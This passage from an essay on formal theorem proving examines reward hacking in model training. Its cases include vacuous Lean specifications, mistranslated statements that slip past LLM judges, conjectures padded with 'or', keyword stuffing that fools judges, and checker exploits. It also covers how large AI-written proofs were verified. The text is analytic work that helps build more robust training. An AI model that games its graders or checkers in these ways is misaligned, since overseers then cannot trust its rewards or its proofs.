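In tests on ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 approved 76.82% of correct translations and 6.47% of deliberately altered ones. Suppose a prover has a 5% chance of proving the faithful version of a hard problem, and always proves a botched version that is much easier. If the reward requires both approval and a proof, the expected rewards are

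$$0.7682 \times 0.05 \approx 0.038 \quad\text{(faithful)}, \qquad 0.0647 \times 1 \approx 0.065 \quad\text{(botched)}.$$

The unfaithful translation earns more reward unless the prover has more than about an 8.4% chance of proving the faithful one. The incentive to mistranslate a problem therefore grows with its difficulty. The judge would probably do worse than this in training, because the autoformalizer would learn to produce the errors that the judge misses.

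Researchers who train models to write program specifications have encountered the same incentive. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a vacuous specification that passes verification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails. Its examples are `ensures true`, which places no constraint on a program's output, and `requires false`, which no input satisfies, so it resembles a theorem with contradictory hypotheses. The training system gives a reward of 0 to both, and to any answer that adds an assumption or changes the program.

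Some autoformalizers can use the checks while they work. The model in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) revises a statement until it passes both a syntax check and a consistency check. Meituan used a version of that model to write the first statements for *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. Repeated checking gives a wrong translation several chances to pass. If DeepSeek-V3's mistakes were independent, it would reject eight wrong translations in a row only 59% of the time. Huang and colleagues put the figure at 16.25% for the smaller judge.

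*StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) replaces the judge with BEq, which tests whether the model's statement is equivalent to a reference statement. Copied English and a bare `False` both fail it. But if the reference is misformalized, the model is rewarded for reproducing the error.

### What a pass-rate reward selects

A conjecturer has no original problem that its statements must match, so trainers usually reward it based on how well a prover does on them. Let p be the prover's pass rate on a conjecture. The table compares three rewards: p, p(1 − p), and a reward that is 1 when 0 < p ≤ 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

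| Pass rate p | Reward p | Reward p(1 − p) | Reward 1 if 0 < p ≤ 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward p is highest for conjectures that the prover always proves, such as `True`. The reward p(1 − p) is zero for such statements and highest for those that the prover proves half the time. The threshold rule gives the same reward to every statement near the limit of the prover's ability and no reward to the rest. None of the rules rewards a conjecture with a pass rate of 0, which may be false or may be a deep theorem that the prover can't yet prove.

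Trainers have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. A conjecture with a true pass rate of 1/8 has a 34% chance of going unproved in all 8 attempts and earning no reward. With 32 attempts, the chance falls to 1.4%.

A better estimate of the pass rate still measures only how this prover does on this statement. At a pass rate of 1/8, the reward is the same for a useful lemma, a tedious calculation with large numbers, a simple fact obscured by irrelevant conditions, and a vacuous statement whose contradictory hypotheses the prover only sometimes notices. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) instructs an AI reviewer to score a conjecture's interest separately from its ambition and its need for new ideas. The lowest score for interest means that few people would care about the result.

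### How Self-play Theorem Prover chooses conjectures

The threshold rule comes from Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained to act as both conjecturer and prover. STP doesn't compute a numerical reward for each conjecture. It selects conjectures and fine-tunes the model to write more like them:

1. The conjecturer receives a statement that the prover has already proved, the proof, and one lemma from that proof. It writes a new statement.
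2. The prover makes 32 attempts at the new statement.
3. STP keeps the conjecture if between 1 and 8 attempts pass and an accepted proof uses the given lemma.
4. It removes duplicates and divides the length of each conjecture's shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture. It discards the 20% with the lowest ratios, which are long statements with short proofs.
5. Each unproved statement in the original dataset adds weight to the conjecture that most resembles it, according to the model's internal representations. A cap stops any one conjecture from collecting too much weight.

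The pass-rate limits control the difficulty of the conjectures, and the lemma and the weighting are meant to keep them relevant. The weighting was added because the conjecturer had early on written mostly algebraic manipulations, even when it started from number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the large share of inequalities in their dataset, LeanWorkbook.

STP produced useful training data. Over the whole run, it proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result was 13.1%. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set and 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems. Conjectures also gave the prover far more to learn from than the unsolved problems did. In an Isabelle run, only 131 of the 2.5 million proofs it wrote for unproved statements were correct.

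Some of the conjectures were odd. One is that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1, although it is always 0. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and note that the inequality isn't tight. Another, which *STP* uses to illustrate the format of the model's output, is that two sums are each at least 3/4 when a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. The first sum simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is at least 9. The second adds three fractions, each equal to 1/(a + b + c)², so it is always 3. Both bounds are far from tight, though the statement looks like a competition inequality. Dong and Ma don't say whether this conjecture survived the filters.

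STP at least starts from statements that people wrote, although a model translated them into Lean. An earlier system, Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts from only the axioms of a mathematical domain and learns conjecturing and proving together, without outside goals. Since it has no human problems to start from, it can't drift away from them as STP can, but it also can't use them to distinguish interesting theorems from merely hard ones.

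### Conjectures padded with "or"

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of drift. Bailey, Wen and colleagues tried to solve a fixed set of 3,323 Lean theorems with a system called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). For each unsolved target, a conjecturer writes a simpler related theorem, and a prover makes 8 attempts at both. A third model, the Guide, scores the conjecture for relevance and clarity. All three models start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

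The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty term. The difficulty term is 0 if the prover never solves the conjecture or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% in the batch, and 1 − p otherwise.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the conjecturer began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". The share of its conjectures with such conclusions rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the target theorems.

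The logic of "or" probably explains why this form earned so much reward. If A is true, then "A or B or C" is true whether or not B and C are, so the conjecturer can add clauses without making the statement false. But the prover has to work out which clause to prove. The conjecturer can thus lower the pass rate of an easy theorem while keeping it above 0.

The padded conjectures gave the prover more solvable problems to train on, but the prover solved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, and the version without the Guide 65.5%. They extrapolated these figures from fitted curves, and they advise caution when two estimates are within 1.1% of each other. The full system was also ahead throughout the run.

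The drift therefore did only modest harm in this experiment. The version without the Guide still did better than one whose conjecturer never learned, because the prover soon mastered everything a fixed conjecturer could produce. Results were much worse when the conjecturer had neither a Guide nor a target theorem to work from. That conjecturer produced many difficult problems, but the prover solved no more targets than when it trained on the targets alone.

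The padding became severe after about 4 million generated outputs, when the number of solvable conjectures also jumped. A short training run could end before the problem appears. Trainers can easily watch for it by tracking the length of conclusions and how often they contain "or".

### Remedies and ways around them

A novelty test removes conjectures that are already known. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) uses the tactic `exact?`, which searches for an existing theorem that proves the statement. If the search succeeds, the conjecture isn't new. But two known theorems joined with "and" would probably pass the test, because the search looks for a single theorem. Every false statement also passes, because no theorem in the library proves it.

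Staying close to a target problem gives the conjecturer a direction. Evidence from SGS suggests that this matters a great deal, since removing both the targets and the Guide eliminated the whole benefit of self-play. Targets don't prevent padding, which still occurred when SGS kept the targets and removed only the Guide. A conjecturer could also restate the target with a slightly weaker conclusion, which would look relevant but might teach the prover little. The target may also be faulty. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, so some of STP's weighting favors conjectures that resemble false statements.

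SGS's separate judge, the Guide, follows a written scoring rule. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 or 1. A complexity of 3 or 4 gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is

$$\text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}).$$

A conjecture "not at all related" to the target gets 1 for relevance, but it scores 4 out of 8 overall if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. If the prover solves it one time in eight, its reward before normalization is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. A conjecture that may help with the target, and is just as simple and free of redundant premises, gets 3 for relevance and scores 6 overall. If the prover solves it half the time, its reward is at most 6 × 1/2 = 3. The irrelevant conjecture gets a higher reward because it is harder. Multiplying by relevance, instead of adding it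 to the other scores, would reduce this advantage.

Bailey and colleagues developed the rule by reading conjectures from a long test run and telling the Guide to mark down the flaws they saw, so it works best against those flaws. A conjecturer could evade the rule by writing "if not A, then B", which is logically the same as "A or B", or by moving the complexity into the premises, which the Guide checks only for redundancy. Bailey and colleagues report no such evasion, but they expect that a Guide that never learns won't be enough for the hardest problems.

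Language-model judges can be gamed without any logical trick. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer, unrelated to theorem proving, whose judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every answer began with a fixed passage full of those words, and the judge's scores rose even though the passage was meaningless. A model could use a theorem's name and comments in a similar way, so trainers should remove both before the judge sees the statement, as Huang and colleagues did with comments.

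The remaining option is to reward usefulness. STP's requirement that a proof use the given lemma is a weak version of this, because a proof can cite a lemma without needing it. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares how a conjecture would change the prover's parameters with how a verified proof of the seed theorem would change them. It rewards the conjecturer when the two changes point in the same direction. A copy of the seed theorem would match perfectly, so one version also multiplies the reward by a measure of novelty.

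Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide to favor conjectures that the prover solves shortly before it solves their targets. This is harder to fake because the conjecturer doesn't write the targets. The Guide would still favor conjectures that didn't help, if the prover was already about to solve the target. In SGS, the prover trained on more of a target's conjectures as it came closer to solving that target, but this would also happen if the prover were improving for other reasons.

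Rewarding usefulness also requires sound targets. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that a model judged unprovable, but told the model to count a theorem with contradictory hypotheses as solvable. If any such theorems remain among the targets, a conjecture that helps the prover find the contradiction would count as useful. Running the test for contradictory hypotheses on the targets before training would remove at least those whose contradictions a prover can find.

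## Does machine checking remove reward hacking or move it?

Padded conjectures and vacuous statements earn rewards through valid proofs, which every checker should accept. But the `apply?` exploit relied on a fault that Lean's developers have since fixed. Some people who work on theorem proving think trainers can make the checker secure enough that exploits hardly matter. Others expect training to keep producing exploits of whatever weaknesses remain, including differences between a statement's formal meaning and its intended meaning.

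### The two arguments

The argument for hardening has three premises:

1. To earn a reward with a bad proof, a policy has to get past specific software, mainly the kernel and the harness.
2. That software can be small enough for experts to read closely, and several teams can write versions of it independently.
3. Repairing a fault protects every later proof.

If all three hold, faults should become so rare and so hard to exploit that a model almost never finds one during training. In *Lean*, the slides for a March talk, De Moura (2026) stresses the small kernel and the fact that others can export a proof and check it themselves. Rute made a similar case in GasStationManager's thread about more robust training. He thought the code open to attack could shrink to a small, heavily inspected core, which developers could strengthen further by verifying the kernel or translating proofs into other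 systems. After that, he expected only very ingenious exploits to remain, such as a true kernel bug.

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Proof assistants grew up among people who wanted correct proofs, so they trust the author of a file in many ways.
2. Training rewards a policy for using any opening, whether or not the trainers know about it.
3. A checker can't tell whether a statement means what someone intended.

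The proof assistant ACL2 illustrates the first premise. Its users can declare a "trust tag" that lets them run arbitrary Lisp code, which they can use to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Whoever adds the tag takes responsibility for soundness. That is reasonable among colleagues but works poorly for a policy in training. GasStationManager concluded from the second premise that trainers face "a constant arms race". Current pipelines push models to break the checker and don't alert anyone when one succeeds.

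The first two premises concern the checker, so hardening it can address them. They don't imply an endless supply of exploits, because training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and each repair leaves fewer exploits that the policy can find. The exploits that provers are known to have learned, such as Meituan's false instances, were short and used ordinary features of Lean.

Sceptics can reply that hardening has often missed flaws. Lean's kernel had soundness bugs through many releases, and the Collatz proof got past two kernels at once. GasStationManager added that some users have to trust more than the kernel. Anyone who wants guarantees about a running program, for example, must also trust the compiler. Rute called these worries fair.

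GasStationManager also proposed having a language model read each accepted proof and judge it without Lean's help. In a small test in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the gap at `apply?` in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof. They also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. A model that makes such mistakes would penalize valid proofs if it set the reward, but it could still help choose which proofs get a stricter check.

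No improvement to the checker can establish the third premise. The large AI-written proofs of late 2026 are a good test of how much that premise matters, because people had to decide what the theorems meant as well as whether the proofs were valid.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

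Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* also points out that the code is too long for anyone to digest. Confidence in the proof therefore had to come from machine checking.

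The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO endorsed, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It works through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault in Lean.

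The first question was unusually easy because Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in a single short formula. It requires every complex number where the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, excluding the negative even numbers and 1. The definition excludes 1 because Lean gives the function a value there, although mathematicians leave it undefined.

Alpöge did not write Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described more than a year before his proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the surrounding theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence that the underlying definitions are correct.

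The other three questions needed a lot of computing. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged these results on the first day:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay each module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
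| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on each module | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Compare the five main theorems with the official statements | All matched, according to con-leche |

Con-leche is a newer checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Users still have to trust set theory, the theorem that states con-leche's correctness, and the software that runs the checker, but experts can examine these once instead of repeating the work for each new proof.

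The checkers read a text export of about 62 gigabytes, so no program hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. The library uses Lean 4.33.1, which has the string fault used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. But that exploit requires an axiom from compiled evaluation, and the list of axioms contains none.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export was still in progress on 22 November, as was the full comparator run. Someone else may have finished checking the export with that kernel sooner. The discrepancy doesn't much weaken the case, because the official kernel had already replayed every module separately.

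On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods. Sutherland put the chance of a hidden problem at about zero, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

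This is the best case so far for hardening. Within about a day, checks by several independent programs gave good reason to trust a proof that nobody had read in full. This was possible because experts had already agreed on a short statement to check the proof against.

### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "exists"

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of several quantum field theories. One of them, pure Yang–Mills theory, is the subject of another Clay prize problem, which requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its particles can't have arbitrarily small masses. OpenAI claimed only the existence proof. In the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI dated the proof in ordinary language to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October.

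OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to lead an assessment. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other four members of his group as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. They had 1,147 pages of prose and about a million lines of Lean to review. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof, which they released only later in the month.

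Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the result does not solve half of the prize problem. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" proved by compactness unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit says OpenAI has proved exactly this excluded form of existence.

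A compactness argument can prove that a limit exists without showing which limit it is or what properties it has. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay between −1 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that some selection of them converges. Taking every other term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where one starts. In quantum field theory, the terms are approximations to a theory, often on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument can show that some selection of them converges without showing that the limiting theory has the properties physicists want.

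Woit has similar objections to the rest of the announcement:

| Theory | OpenAI's description | Woit's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory | A proof of existence, which is part of the prize problem | The problem's official description excludes this form of existence |
| Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks | A rigorous existence proof | It shows none of the expected physics, such as the confinement of quarks |
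| An SU(5) gauge theory | A "unified completion of the Standard Model" | It has no Higgs field, so it has nothing to do with the Standard Model |

None of these objections is about Lean accepting an invalid proof. If Woit has described the Yang–Mills theorem correctly, the official wording supports him on the prize. But Jaffe, who co-wrote that wording, is in the group that judged the existence part solved. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which it could be without meeting the terms of the prize. Checking the proof with more kernels would not settle the dispute, because they would all check the same theorem. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's model chose a weaker form of existence because it was easier to prove.

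### How much there is to read

Buzzard describes other statements that are far harder to read than the Riemann hypothesis. Axiom Math has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. These definitions include the sporadic groups, the 26 cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

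Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom Math stated the classification correctly is that its system proved the statement. This makes sense, because many mistakes would have made the theorem false. If one definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. But a definition loose enough to include many other groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof is weak evidence against mistakes of that sort. The evidence is weaker still if one model wrote both the definitions and the proof and its training rewarded it for statements it could prove.

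Lean code may also cover only part of what a paper claims. Of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code proved more, so this is not an exploit. But a reader who learned only that the paper came with Lean code could overestimate how much of it had been checked.

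OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had a different mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the written proof.

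Checking in Lean still guards against ordinary errors. Three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### When the proof is about a program

Mathematicians can check a formal version of a famous conjecture against wording they have agreed on for decades, but most programs have no such wording. As Cade Metz of the New York Times explains, someone first has to write a specification of how the program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

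Some specifications are much shorter than the program. A sorting routine should return the same items in order, however complicated its method. But a short specification can leave out a lot. De Moura's March slides describe how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input". De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the slides of a talk in May, gives the theorem. With simpler names, it reads:

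```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided that the data is smaller than 1024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. These two functions satisfy the same requirement without compressing anything:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
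def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

They work for data of any size. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input or to use zlib's format. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, which matter for security because attackers don't have to use the official compressor. The real conversion also passed zlib's test suite, but the toy version should fail any test that uses existing zlib files. A trainer who rewarded only a proof of the theorem would give both versions the same reward.

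Adding the missing requirements makes the specification longer, and the task can become large, as it did when Google DeepMind verified the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team verified the compiled program. Users therefore don't have to trust the compiler that produced it, but they still have to trust a Lean model of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's behavior. AI agents wrote the first version of that model and helped draft the specifications for the cryptography.

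The project produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million on the individual instructions. An agent flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, they had about 65,000 lines to read, more than ten times the number that define the groups in Axiom Math's classification. They also could have left a mistake unread if the agent failed to flag it.

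*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) goes further and has agents write both the specifications and the proofs, with almost no human involvement. On three codebases, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are much stronger evidence than the number of theorems, because a developer can often confirm a bug by running the program, regardless of who wrote the specification. Agents can prove theorems even when the specification is empty.

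### Repairs and judgments

Fixing the `apply?` bug in Lean protected every later training run on a repaired version from that bug, while correcting CombiBench's problem about ubiquitous words repaired only one statement. The benefit of checking shared definitions falls between these two. If experts check Mathlib's zeta function or a Lean model of a processor, every later statement that uses it benefits, but someone still has to check how each statement combines the definitions.

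Proof checking and statement review also differ in cost. Nanoda's check of the entire Riemann proof used about 37 thread-hours, a small expense for a company that trains large models. Expert review for FormalMATH cost nearly $7 per statement and still missed some faults. Alpöge's project had five main theorems for people to check, whereas a training set can have hundreds of thousands of statements that no person has read. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that checkers can handle an enormous proof, but it provides little evidence about how many rewards in training go to proofs of faulty statements.

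Whether hardening removes exploits or moves them also depends on how the policy responds. Suppose a harness accepts 1,000 proofs, of which 100 exploit the checker and 50 prove misformalized statements. If trainers repair the checker and nothing else changes, false rewards fall from 150 in 1,000 (15%) to 50 in 900 (under 6%). The remaining 50 all come from misformalized statements, but that number has not grown. Exploits would move only if the policy, having lost one source of reward, got better at finding misformalized statements.

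Meituan's repaired run comes closest to testing this. The pass rate didn't surge again, which suggests that the policy found no equally easy exploit. But the new check couldn't detect a fault in the official problem. A trainer could measure any shift toward exploiting such faults by planting the same misformalized statements in two runs, one with a weak checker and one with a strong one, and comparing how often each policy gets a proof of them accepted.
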